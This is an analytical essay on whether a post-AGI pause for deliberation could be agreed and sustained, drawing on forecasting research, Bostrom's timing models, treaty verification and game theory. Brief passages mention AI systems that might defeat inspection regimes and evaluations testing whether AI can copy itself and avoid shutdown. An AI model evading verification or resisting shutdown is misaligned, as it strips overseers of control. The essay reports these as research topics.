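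The post that announced the Metaculus series, *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, recommends deferring to the community on short-term geopolitical questions. For certain long-term ones, it advises looking at how forecasters reason before giving their numbers much weight. Its author puts the chance of doom from AI at around 60%, while Metaculus forecasters in 2026 gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Doom can include later or lesser disasters, but the gap is still very wide.

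Bad incentives may explain part of it. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking comment that recommends entering the lowest possible probability on a Metaculus question about extinction by 2100, since the forecaster collects the points if humanity survives and nobody will care about the score otherwise.

In his 2019 review *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. For example, nobody can score a prediction that computers will "transform education" without deciding what counts as transformation. Few forecasters had said how confident they were, and researchers had rarely compared the results with a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing would change. Muehlhauser concluded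 that we can learn little from past attempts about how well people could forecast over decades if they tried seriously.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, used better data. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, and various national borders to change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock's team chose these topics because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a fair chance.

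Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy declined over longer periods in both areas, and declined faster on topics where expertise hadn't helped even over short periods. The specialists' advantage also depended on a few events. It would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022 and vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

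Keeping a pause is arguably more like nuclear proliferation than a border change, since a government has to decide whether to take a step that its rivals fear. People who study arms control may therefore have useful opinions about how long a pause would last. But Tetlock's experts were forecasting a world that changed slowly. If AI produced a century of change each decade, a twenty-year forecast would cover eight times as much change as the longest forecasts in his study.

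Metaculus has existed only since 2015, so no forecaster there has been scored on a twenty-year prediction. In 2022 it asked people to predict 30 measures of human progress, including life expectancy and nuclear stockpiles, at several points up to a hundred years ahead. Metaculus's report on the project raises the possibility of global governance by 2122 and acknowledges that forecasts are less accurate over longer periods. Metaculus offered $8,000 for accurate one-year forecasts and another $8,000 for accurate three-year forecasts, but for periods of ten years or more it offered $4,000 for good comments instead of accuracy.

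Recruiting superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, may not be enough to make such forecasts reliable. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* says there is limited evidence that their advantage extends to AI, to long periods or to events unlike the ones they have practised on. Forecasting a pause after AGI involves all three. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that superforecasters don't share many of his views. He thinks people who reasoned about the details of COVID-19, solar power and AI did better than those who relied on broad historical trends, but he admits he checked this only informally.

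Seeing whether a pause happens would be of limited help in judging the forecasters. Suppose a pessimist gives a pause a 5% chance, an optimist gives it 20%, and no pause happens. The pessimist had assigned 95% to this result and the optimist 80%, so it favours the pessimist by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1. We would need their forecasts on many related questions to learn whose judgement was better.

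### Three ways to score forecasts early

The problem is worst for questions such as Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition to a world with radically smarter-than-human* (2020), which is not due to resolve until 2300. It had 451 forecasters and a forecast of 50%. Researchers have developed several ways to reward careful forecasting before such questions resolve.

**Reciprocal scoring**, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), scores forecasts against another group's forecasts when the true answer isn't available. Organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters, keep them apart, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. People can't see the other group's forecasts, so their best strategy is usually to work out what a careful person would conclude.

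Suppose group B's median forecast for a deliberation pause is 6%. A member of group A who predicted 4% is off by 2 percentage points, and one who predicted 30% is off by 24. If the penalty is the square of the error, the second member's penalty is 144 times the first's. The organisers can pay everyone that week.

The weakness is that forecasters lose money if they alone are right. Someone who has an excellent reason to expect a pause should still write 6% if she thinks the other group has missed it. The groups could also coordinate without talking by copying a public number, such as the 5% on Metaculus. The choice of group also matters, because in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters generally gave lower estimates than subject experts, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

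**Forecasting future forecasts** means judging today's forecast against a later panel's. If the panel will be sensible, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities it might give, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments will have made serious progress towards a pause by 2032, and that a panel would put the probability of a pause at 15% if they have and 2% if they haven't. Today's forecast should then be 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 2%, or 5.9%.

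Organisers can also chain panels, so that the 2032 panel would predict what a 2037 panel will say, and so on. Nine five-year links would run from 2027 to 2072, by which time a pause that began in 2050 would have lasted twenty years.

However, small errors can build up along the chain. If each panel overestimates the next one's forecast by a tenth, nine links turn a 5% forecast into almost 12%. Panels may also change their forecasts for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Someone predicting the Metaculus singleton forecast in October 2024 would have had to foresee a fall of 17 points in about a year. That fall might have depended on which forecasters joined, left or updated.

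**Conditional trees** break a distant question into earlier events. Forecasters estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the final outcome would be with and without it. The best events could go either way and would change people's minds about the final outcome.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics of AI risk and people worried about it to look for such events. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the strongest was whether METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics generally did not find theoretical arguments persuasive but would respond to a real demonstration. The worried group would become less worried if years of progress passed without one.

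A small probability tree for a deliberation pause could branch on treaties. We base the chance of each path below on Metaculus forecasts of 5% for a treaty limiting AGI before 2030 and 40% for any AI treaty by 2040, assuming that a treaty limiting AGI would also count as an AI treaty. We invented the chances of a pause to show the method, so they are not considered estimates.

| Path | Chance of this path | Chance of a pause if it happens | Contribution |
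|---|---|---|---|
| US-China treaty limiting AGI before 2030 | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| No such treaty by then, but some US-China AI treaty by 2040 | 35% | 8% | 2.8% |
| No US-China AI treaty by 2040 | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.0% |

Most of the total comes from the middle row, even though a treaty limiting AGI would raise the chance of a pause more. It is therefore more useful to watch for any AI treaty by 2040 than for one limiting AGI. If there is a treaty by then, the forecast rises from 5% to 9.5%, and if there isn't, it falls to 2%.

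But nobody can check the third column any sooner than the original question. By 2040 we would know how well forecasters had predicted the treaties, but not whether 8% was a reasonable chance of a pause after one. If the chance without a treaty were 4% instead of 2%, the total would rise to 6.2%, and knowing whether a treaty was signed wouldn't tell us which number was right. A treaty might also result from public fear that would have led to a pause anyway, so a government that signed one might not make a pause more likely.

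## Would those who hold power after AGI want to wait?

Even if inspectors could detect any breach of a pause and governments could punish it, the people in charge would still have to want to pause. Whether they would depends on what they expect to learn and what they would lose by waiting.

### The case for waiting

A hypothetical government must choose between two incompatible plans for settling the galaxy. It thinks there is a 60% chance that plan A is right and a 40% chance that plan B is. The right plan is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. If the government chooses now, it picks A and expects 60. If it first holds an inquiry that identifies the right plan 90% of the time, it expects 90. The difference of 30 is the option value of waiting, which the government gains by keeping both plans available until it knows more.

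Waiting has this value only because nobody can undo the choice. If the government could switch plans easily, it would start on A now and correct any mistake later. For waiting to have value, the government must also be unsure and expect to learn something. MacAskill thinks people should assume they have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, since they have so much left to learn about morality and what is physically possible. A mistake could also be much worse than a missed opportunity. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* gives the example of a slave-owning oligarchy that rules the galaxy.

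In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed in settling space. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than ten trillion lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades would use up almost none of the time available. For utilitarians, cutting the risk of permanent ruin by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

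We can write the comparison as an inequality. Let *v*₀ be the value of the future if people act at once, as a share of the best feasible future, and let *v*₁ be its value if they wait first. Let *D* be the length of the wait, *T* the time available, and *r* the extra chance that something goes permanently wrong during the wait. Waiting is better if:

*v*₁ × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *D*/*T*) > *v*₀

MacAskill suggests that a future in which humanity survives may be worth less than 10% of the best feasible one, so we can set *v*₀ at 10%. If the future lasts a billion years, a 20-year pause that adds no risk is worthwhile if it raises the future's value above 10.0000002%. A 10,000-year pause would only have to raise it above 10.0001%.

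The risk of extinction during a pause matters far more than the delay itself. Scott Alexander's invented figures for a long pause imply a 0.5% chance each year that humanity destroys itself, or 9.5% over twenty years. If all of that risk came from waiting, the pause would have to raise the future's value to about 11% to be worthwhile. This seems achievable if people use the time well. But at the same yearly risk, humanity would almost certainly destroy itself during a 10,000-year pause.

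Superintelligent advisers might make the world much safer than Alexander assumes. But the steps that made it safer might be irreversible, as Stocker and Hanson warn. Permanent worldwide surveillance, for example, would leave people with less to decide.

### What waiting costs people alive today

Few voters or governments give much weight to people who might live millions of years from now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 1.2 billion over twenty years.

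His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. It also assumes that superintelligence, if it worked, would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately would lengthen the average life unless it had a more than 97% chance of killing everyone, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years works out to an average of about 40 years.

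People may still want to wait if research is making the launch safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by five percentage points, while about 2.5% of people in the model die. The best wait is 9.4 years. By then the risk is about 19%, and another year would cut it by less than two points, which is too little to make up for the deaths.

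Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research goes fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the finished system. He works out the best pause for 56 combinations of eight scenarios and seven levels of starting risk. The table summarises the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for different death rates during the pause. The discount rate is how much less people care about each further year.

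| Yearly chance of dying during the pause | Discount rate | Longest of the 56 best pauses | Best pauses of 20 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 (the model's current rate) | 3% | 6.3 years | 0 of 56 |
| 1 in 20 | 3% | 6.3 years | 0 of 56 |
| 1 in 1,400 | 3% | 26.4 years | 2 of 56 |
| 1 in 1,400 | 1.5% | 43.0 years | 9 of 56 |

All eleven pauses of twenty years or more require a starting risk of at least 80%. Bostrom concludes that people should often move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

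The assumed death rate of one in 40 people a year probably makes waiting look worse than it is. At that rate, 39% of people would die within twenty years. At the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day, the figure is closer to 15% of the world's population, because most people are young or middle-aged and most of their risk of dying comes later in life. With more realistic death rates, somewhat longer pauses would therefore be better.

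Bostrom's pauses also differ from a deliberation pause in ways that affect both sides of the calculation. His pauses delay the cures because nobody deploys the AI until they end. A deliberation pause starts after AI has transformed the world, and under the full question the parties may go on treating illness during it. If everyone already had the health of a 20-year-old, only about 1.4% of people would die during a twenty-year pause.

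But people alive today would also gain less from a deliberation pause. In Bostrom's models, they wait so that AI is less likely to kill them, whereas a deliberation pause is meant to keep humanity from making poor use of distant galaxies, which mostly matters to people who don't exist yet. A selfish person who had been cured of ageing would lose and gain little by waiting, so a modest profit or a dislike of the rival government could determine their choice.

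Selfish people might care more about how governments divide up space if extra resources could greatly extend their lives. Bostrom noted in 2003 that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, which suggests that owning a galaxy might add little to anyone's life. However, he thought new technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers. Even then, selfish people might prefer a quick division to a thoughtful one.

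The cures may also arrive too late to make a pause popular. To qualify, a pause must begin within five years of transformative AI's arrival. Bostrom points out that new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. Voters could still be dying of diseases that AI seemed about to cure, and opponents could blame a pause for the delay even if the treaty exempted medicine.

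The growth lost to a pause depends on how fast the economy grows. At 7.4% a year, the rate that Metaculus forecasters expect five years after AGI, the world economy would quadruple in twenty years without anyone settling space. Much faster growth would run into limits on Earth. Sunlight brings the Earth roughly nine thousand times as much energy as people now use. If people's energy use doubled every year, it would match that amount after about thirteen years, and companies would be pressing to build in space well before the pause was over.

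### Who would oppose a pause

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. National leaders tend to be both rich and old. In October 2026 the presidents of the United States and China are 80 and 73, and a twenty-year pause starting now would end when they were 100 and 93. Leaders may also care about their grandchildren, who have more time, but Bostrom thinks younger people's concern for their parents roughly cancels this out.

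People don't always want what is in their interest according to such a model. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Yet in *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom himself wrote in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach.

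Selfishness matters more if a few people make the decision. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent from launching superintelligence, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. In Binder's model, it is best to launch once the yearly proportional improvement in safety no longer exceeds the yearly background risk. A similar rule for deliberation would be to continue as long as another year of thought improves people's prospects more than that year's dangers reduce them. Under this rule, a selfish ruler who expects to die soon would stop deliberating long before humanity as a whole would.

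A government that leads the race has a different reason to refuse. Suppose it expects to control 80% of the resources in space if it acts now, and 40% after a pause in which other countries catch up. It would then gain from waiting only if the pause more than doubled the value of each share by its own standards. If the future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one without a pause, the pause would have to raise that above 20% for the government to gain, but only to about 11% for humanity as a whole to gain. A government that expects to lose the race would be much easier to persuade to wait.

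Some groups are already certain of their values. In the example of the two plans, suppose a religious or revolutionary government is 99% sure that plan A is right. An inquiry that is right 90% of the time then reports in favour of B. The odds on A fall from 99:1 to 11:1, so the government still chooses A. Since no result could change its decision, it gains nothing by waiting for the inquiry. The same is true of anyone who starts out more than 90% sure. *Long Reflection Reading List* includes an essay by David Althaus on malevolence and ideological fanaticism. He thinks people with these traits may resist a long reflection.

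Once a pause has begun, though, the people in charge might keep putting off its end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. Even if no individual changes their mind, power may pass from one group of healthy, comfortable people to another, each with its own reasons to wait. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but it could happen under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A pause might therefore be more likely to last twenty years than the enthusiasm for starting one suggests.

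### Could AI do the reflecting in weeks?

Leaders who accept the case for waiting may still see no need to wait for decades. According to Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List*, people discussing the idea in private take seriously the possibility of a reflection lasting only weeks, with fast AI systems doing most of the thinking.

One commenter goes further and argues that any AI capable of protecting a long reflection would make it unnecessary. The AI would have to block manipulation without blocking good arguments. Suppose somebody complains that it is unfair for her to have less influence just because she hates posting on Facebook. If the AI corrects for this and every similar unfairness, it must already have a good idea of what a fair debate would conclude. It could then calculate the answer directly, in what the commenter calls a "Hard Reflection", and people would only be acting out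 the result. If it doesn't correct for these unfairnesses, the people who post the most might decide the future.

This is a good argument against spending thousands of years on philosophy, but it assumes there is one answer to find. People's conclusions may depend on which arguments they hear first, and two equally reasonable ways of calculating what humanity would want could give different answers. Somebody would then have to make a political decision about which one to use.

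An AI's philosophy is also hard to check. Engineers can test a bridge an AI designed, but there is no similar test for a theory of what makes life worth living. Some plans therefore allow five to ten years after AGI to build AI systems that people can safely defer to. A pause of that length would be useful, but the forecast would resolve as "no".

Even a correct answer would need public support. Suppose that after six weeks an AI reports that Catholics, Communists and libertarians would all eventually agree on how to divide up the galaxies. Each group would have reason to distrust the AI's developers, and none would have consented to anything. They would want their own representatives, their own AI advisers and a chance to object. Meeting those demands could easily take years, though perhaps fewer than twenty.

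A leader who wants to seem responsible will probably find a six-week delay much easier to accept than a twenty-year one. If AI advisers are good, some delay after AGI becomes more likely, but one long enough to count as a pause for deliberation may become less likely.

### Would people become wiser while they waited?

The case for waiting depends on people making better decisions later. Larks (2022) worries in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* that restrictions on physical progress would make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. People who understand how the world works do better in war and commerce, and a society that stops facing practical problems may lose touch with reality. Japan cut itself off from most of the world between the 1630s and the 1850s, and its isolation did not produce any great intellectual advance.

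The comparison with Japan's isolation is weaker for a twenty-year pause. Japan's isolation lasted ten times as long and kept out foreign ideas as well as ships. Under the full question's definition of a pause, people could continue to trade, build and do science on Earth, and run a small amount of industry in space. Larks's objection applies better to a ten-thousand-year reflection.

Politics could also make values worse. Wei Dai's example, the Cultural Revolution, lasted from 1966 to 1976, half as long as the shortest deliberation pause. If each of two leading powers had a 2% chance a year of a similar upheaval, the chance of at least one over twenty years would be 55%. The person Dai was talking to expected longer trends, such as the end of slavery, to outlast such upheavals. But Dai feared that new technology might keep upheavals from fading. In that case, a movement that controlled every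 child's AI tutor could remain in power long after its supporters would otherwise have lost interest.

In the inequality, this fear lowers *v*₁, the value of the future after a pause. It also gives leaders a reason to act early. A president who thinks the next generation will have worse values than her own may prefer to settle the future while she can, and her opponents at home may feel the same way about her.

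MacAskill doubts that people would find the best future even if they survived the transition and were free to look for it. He and Fin Moorhouse compare that future to an uninhabited island, which a ship will probably miss if the island is small and the crew isn't steering towards it. A pause would give people more time to look for the best future, but they would still have to want to reach it.

MacAskill also points out that most people care much more about avoiding a catastrophe soon than about how well things go in the long run. People asked to imagine utopia might describe their own society without its worst problems and with plenty of everything they already want. After a successful transition, many people could be living in a world like that and have little sense that anything was missing, even if the future was on course to be worth a tenth of what it could be. Fear can therefore motivate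 a safety pause much more easily than a deliberation pause.

This also affects which leaders would agree to a pause. Suppose that in half of possible futures leaders are open-minded, with a 20% chance of starting a pause, and in the other half they are dogmatic, with a 1% chance. The overall chance of a pause is then 10.5%, and about 95% of pauses would happen under open-minded leaders. Those leaders would probably have made better decisions than the dogmatic ones even without a pause.

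## Could a worldwide pause be agreed and kept for decades?

Even if the main powers want to wait, they still have to agree on what to forbid, and then rely on each other to comply through several changes of government. How hard that is depends largely on how much the pause has to prevent.

### How much would a pause have to prevent?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) that a worldwide pause would have to prevent a great deal, because ordinary life produces irreversible change all the time. Many small choices that point the same way can add up, within a few decades, to something extremely hard to undo. For example, no government decided that the world's cities should depend on cars, but rebuilding them all without cars would now take generations. To stop such drift for centuries, officials would have to police millions of everyday decisions, which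 is far more intrusive than preventing a nuclear war. Hanson says that coordination on this scale would deserve to be called "world government".

He also fears that the pause would never end. People who grew up in a static world of debate might come to see it as the proper way to live. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it. Suppose twenty blocs must agree unanimously to end it, and each is independently 90% likely to vote in favour. The motion has only a 12% chance of passing. If the pause instead expires unless all twenty vote to renew it, and each is again 90% likely to vote in favour, it has an 88% chance of ending at the first vote. The parties therefore have to choose whether they would rather risk a pause that lasts too long or one that ends too soon.

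One reply is that a pause needs to bar only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. People could rebuild their cities if they wanted to badly enough, but they couldn't call back a fleet of probes on its way to other galaxies. Society could keep changing in most ways as long as people kept looking for the truth and could still act on what they found.

If a change counts as reversible "in principle" however hard it would be to reverse, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible, since a large enough army could retake even a galaxy. A treaty would have to limit how difficult a reversal could be or list the forbidden steps by name, as the full question does. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions. A twenty-year suspension of two or three named steps is close to what he accepts, so his objection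 applies mainly to pauses that last for centuries.

Felix Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that preparing for a long reflection could mean settling some of the questions it is supposed to answer. His main example is nuclear war. Physicists understand the bombs well, and the danger comes from politics. Removing that danger for good would probably take a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to have either is one of the questions people are supposed to reflect on first. He makes the same point about human nature. If people had to make themselves cleverer to reflect well, or live much longer to care how the reflection ended, they would have remade humanity before deciding whether they should.

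This is a serious problem for Ord's plan, which puts existential security first. A twenty-year pause can begin without existential security. Governments could keep their separate armies and even their nuclear weapons, and accept the roughly one-in-ten chance of disaster that Scott Alexander's figures imply. Stocker's objection still applies to any system for enforcing the pause, since inspectors with access to every data centre on Earth may be hard to remove later.

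### A treaty among rivals

The most obvious way to hold a pause is for rival governments to sign a treaty and check on each other. The checks would depend on which step was paused. Rocket launches are hard to hide because satellites can detect the heat of the exhaust. AI systems are much harder to monitor, since a company could permanently fix the values of a million of them inside a building that looks like any other data centre. To detect this, inspectors would need to know what the world's AI chips were doing. Enforcing a safety pause would require the same information, so most of the relevant research comes from work on safety pauses.

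MIRI's draft treaty, which its designers think might have to last for decades, shows how much inspection a pause could involve. It would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips by combining supply records, electricity use, spying and whistleblower tips. Inspectors would rely on physical access to the chips at first, while engineers worked on tamper-resistant monitoring inside them.

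*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification. Some are built into the chips, some use separate equipment, and some depend on people. Inspectors might tap the cables between machines, rerun a sample of the work to see if they get the same result, or use simple analog sensors to estimate how hard the chips are working. If each layer catches half of all violations and the layers fail independently, all six together miss only 1 in 64, but if one trick can defeat them all, they are no better than a single layer.

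Advanced AI could find such tricks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses whether highly capable AI would make verification ineffective. For a pause that begins after AGI, this matters more than almost any other technical question. Even human programmers can be surprisingly good at this kind of deception. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a 2015 contest to write dishonest software for nuclear inspections. The winning program looked honest to anyone reading its code, but it could identify an object as a warhead when the object contained only a trace of nuclear material. A country could have used it to take credit for dismantling weapons that it still had.

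Good inspections wouldn't solve every problem. In an example from Assadi, two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60:40 and avoid the deaths a war would cause. But the first country would then be stronger and could demand more, so the second might prefer to fight now. Parties to a pause would have the same worry about anyone who gained strength during it.

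Assadi discusses two remedies. Governments could put large sums in escrow and lose them if they cheat, as Jon Hovi and his collaborators suggested for environmental treaties. Or rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement without further instructions. Escrow seems better suited to pollution than to space, because no government could deposit anything worth as much as a galaxy. Treaty bots could be more powerful, but each side would have to trust a machine the other helped design. Building them would also be irreversible if nobody could switch them off.

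*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when governments would keep a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both, while pausing carries none. If both states fear the catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it somewhat less, they pause only if they trust each other. If they fear it less still, both may race, especially if neither is ahead. When one state is ahead, it may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the other races because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up.

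A simplified model shows why a deliberation pause is harder to hold than a safety pause. Suppose two equal rivals value winning at 1 and losing at 0, and each has an even chance of winning if both pause. A state that races alone wins 90% of the time unless there is a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 15%, racing is worth 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be, while pausing is worth 0.5. Each side therefore keeps the pause if *C* is above about 1.8. If safety research cuts the risk to 1%, *C* has to be above 39, because each side has much less reason to fear racing.

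The parties could replace that fear by making defeat less bad. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the threshold for *C* at a 15% risk falls from 1.8 to about 0.9. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Their paper is a preprint and models only two players and no inspectors, so it is better evidence about the direction of these effects than about their size. But it suggests that rivals who want a deliberation pause should first guarantee each other a share of whatever comes afterwards.

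### A coalition that controls the computing power

A few governments might instead deny everyone else the means to break the pause. MIRI's proposal is closer to this than to a treaty among equals. The United States and China would form the original executive council. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI, and those that refused would face sanctions. If sanctions failed, the coalition would disrupt forbidden projects.

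The coalition would have to enforce the pause on other countries for a long time. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. So for about eighteen years of a twenty-year pause, the coalition would be holding back countries able to overtake it.

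Control over chips makes a pause possible at first, because few companies can make them and the coalition can track each new one. But the same chips do more every year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a given AI workload by at least three-quarters a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion now, which only governments and the largest companies can afford, will cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten, which many households could afford. The trend could slow, but a coalition would be unwise to count on it.

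This is why MIRI would also restrict research on algorithms. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the computing needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of 100 in just over four years. A run small enough to need no monitoring could then produce a model that had once required the largest run the treaty allowed. Preventing this means monitoring what researchers write as well as monitoring data centres, which brings the coalition closer to the kind of government Hanson describes.

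A coalition enforcing a deliberation pause could let AI keep improving and would only have to stop people from using it for the forbidden steps. If the coalition has 90% of the world's computing power, it could use up to nine times as much to monitor outsiders as they could use to evade it. That ratio could last even if everyone's AI got much better. It would be less useful if attack became far easier than defence, for instance if a small team could launch a probe that built copies of itself from asteroids.

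The agreement probably has to come early. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people can share power after AGI only if they work on the arrangements beforehand. Once one party has clearly won, it has little to gain from a deal. They also recommend spreading data centres and chip-making among democratic countries so that nobody can seize control. This would make tyranny less likely but increase the number of governments that could break a pause.

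The members of a coalition that succeeded in enforcing the pause might also be tempted to end it. Two governments strong enough to keep everyone else out of space could divide it between themselves whenever they liked.

### One dominant power

A single power could impose a pause if it got far enough ahead. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world's output to about 15%. A similar jump could take a country that now produces 15% to around 95%. The country might not need economic growth, because a nuclear power that learned to block everyone else's missiles could threaten the world with its own.

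A dominant power could impose a pause without a treaty or its rivals' consent, and would then only have to watch for challengers. But the pause would last only as long as its government wanted it. If the ruler or a successor had a 5% chance each year of ending it, the pause would have only a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. A government that had just taken over the world would also be unlikely to put off deciding what to do with it.

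If a single world government did pause, the pause might never end. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anybody. Its officials would also find it easier to prevent all change than to work out which changes threatened the regime. Hanson's endless pause could therefore happen under a ruler with no interest in philosophy. The full question requires at least two independent governments, so it excludes this route.

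### The chance that nobody breaks out

A treaty fails if even one party breaks out by taking a forbidden step. If each of *N* parties has the same independent chance *h* of breaking out each year, the chance that none has done so after *T* years is (1 − *h*) to the power *NT*. The table uses a yearly risk of 0.5% for each party, or about one breakout per party every two centuries.

| Parties able to break out | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 30 years | Highest yearly risk per party for even odds over 20 years |
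|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 74% | 1 in 58 |
| 5 | 61% | 47% | 1 in 145 |
| 10 | 37% | 22% | 1 in 289 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 1,443 |

The chance that a pause holds depends as much on the number of parties as on the number of years. At the same yearly risk per party, ten parties are as likely to last six years as two are to last thirty. The 3% yearly risk assumed for a whole pause in earlier examples works out to about 1.5% for each of two parties, or 0.3% for each of ten. *N* is the number of parties that could take a forbidden step, whether or not they have signed the treaty. If cheap AI lets companies and rich individuals reach space on their own, *N* could rise from two to fifty without any change to the treaty.

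Stocker thinks that if the parties expect somebody to break the pause, somebody certainly will. The more likely a party thinks a breakout is, the less it expects to gain by waiting, and the more likely it is to break the pause itself. He concludes that selfish parties who understood this would put the chance of completing the reflection at zero.

His mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't always lead to zero. Suppose a party gets 100 if the pause runs its course, 60 if it breaks out first and 10 if someone else does. It should wait if it thinks the chance that all the others will hold is at least 56%. With nine others, each 95% likely to hold, that chance is 63%, so it waits. If its confidence in each of them falls to 93%, the chance is 52%, so it breaks out. With only one other party, it would wait in both cases. A pause among many parties could therefore seem secure and then collapse after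 a small loss of trust.

Deterrence makes this less likely. If the others could punish a breakout so that it was worth 30 instead of 60, the party would wait unless the chance of everyone else holding fell below 22%. Threats work less well when the prize is very large. If a successful breakout is worth 100 times what a party would lose by being caught in time, its rivals need a better than 99% chance of catching it to deter it. Six independent layers of inspection that each catch half of all breakouts would together catch 98.4%, which isn't quite enough. If each layer caught 60%, together they would catch 99.6%.

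Punishment is harder with fewer parties, however. Nine governments can credibly threaten a tenth, but if there are only two, punishing a breakout could mean a war between equals. Each party may therefore be more likely to break out when there are two than when there are ten, which would reduce the advantage of having fewer parties shown in the table.

Inspectors will also accuse innocent parties. Suppose they catch 95% of breakouts but wrongly accuse 2% of honest parties each year. If each party has a 0.5% chance of breaking out in a given year, only about one accusation in five would be correct, and a pause with ten parties would produce around four false accusations in twenty years. If the penalty for a first accusation is an attack, inspections could start a war that ends the pause. The parties would need the means and time to investigate an accusation before acting on it.

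The formula also assumes that breakouts are independent. If all ten parties broke out in the same year or not at all, the pause would be no riskier than with one party, with an 86% chance of lasting thirty years. For a given risk per party, correlation between breakouts therefore makes the pause more likely to last.

In practice, though, events that lead several parties to break out together probably also raise each party's risk of breaking out. A party that suspects its rival of preparing to settle space has a reason to go first. Suppose that one year in twenty brings a crisis that raises each party's risk for that year from 0.5% to 10%. A crisis year then has a 65% chance of ending a ten-party pause, compared with 5% for a normal year, and the chance that the pause lasts twenty years falls from 37% to 19%. Forecasters should therefore pay close attention to how the parties would handle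 a crisis.

Uncertainty about the risk makes a long pause somewhat more likely. Suppose the yearly risk per party is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%, instead of a known 0.5%. The average is the same, but the chance that ten parties last thirty years rises from 22% to 40%, because almost all long pauses happen when the risk is 0.1%. If such a pause survived its first ten years, its chance of lasting another twenty would be 62%, so forecasters should become considerably more confident in a pause that has lasted a decade.

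### Competition or permanent control

Assadi considers what happens if nobody can restrain competition. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and less well nourished than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers were driven away, died out or had to take up farming.

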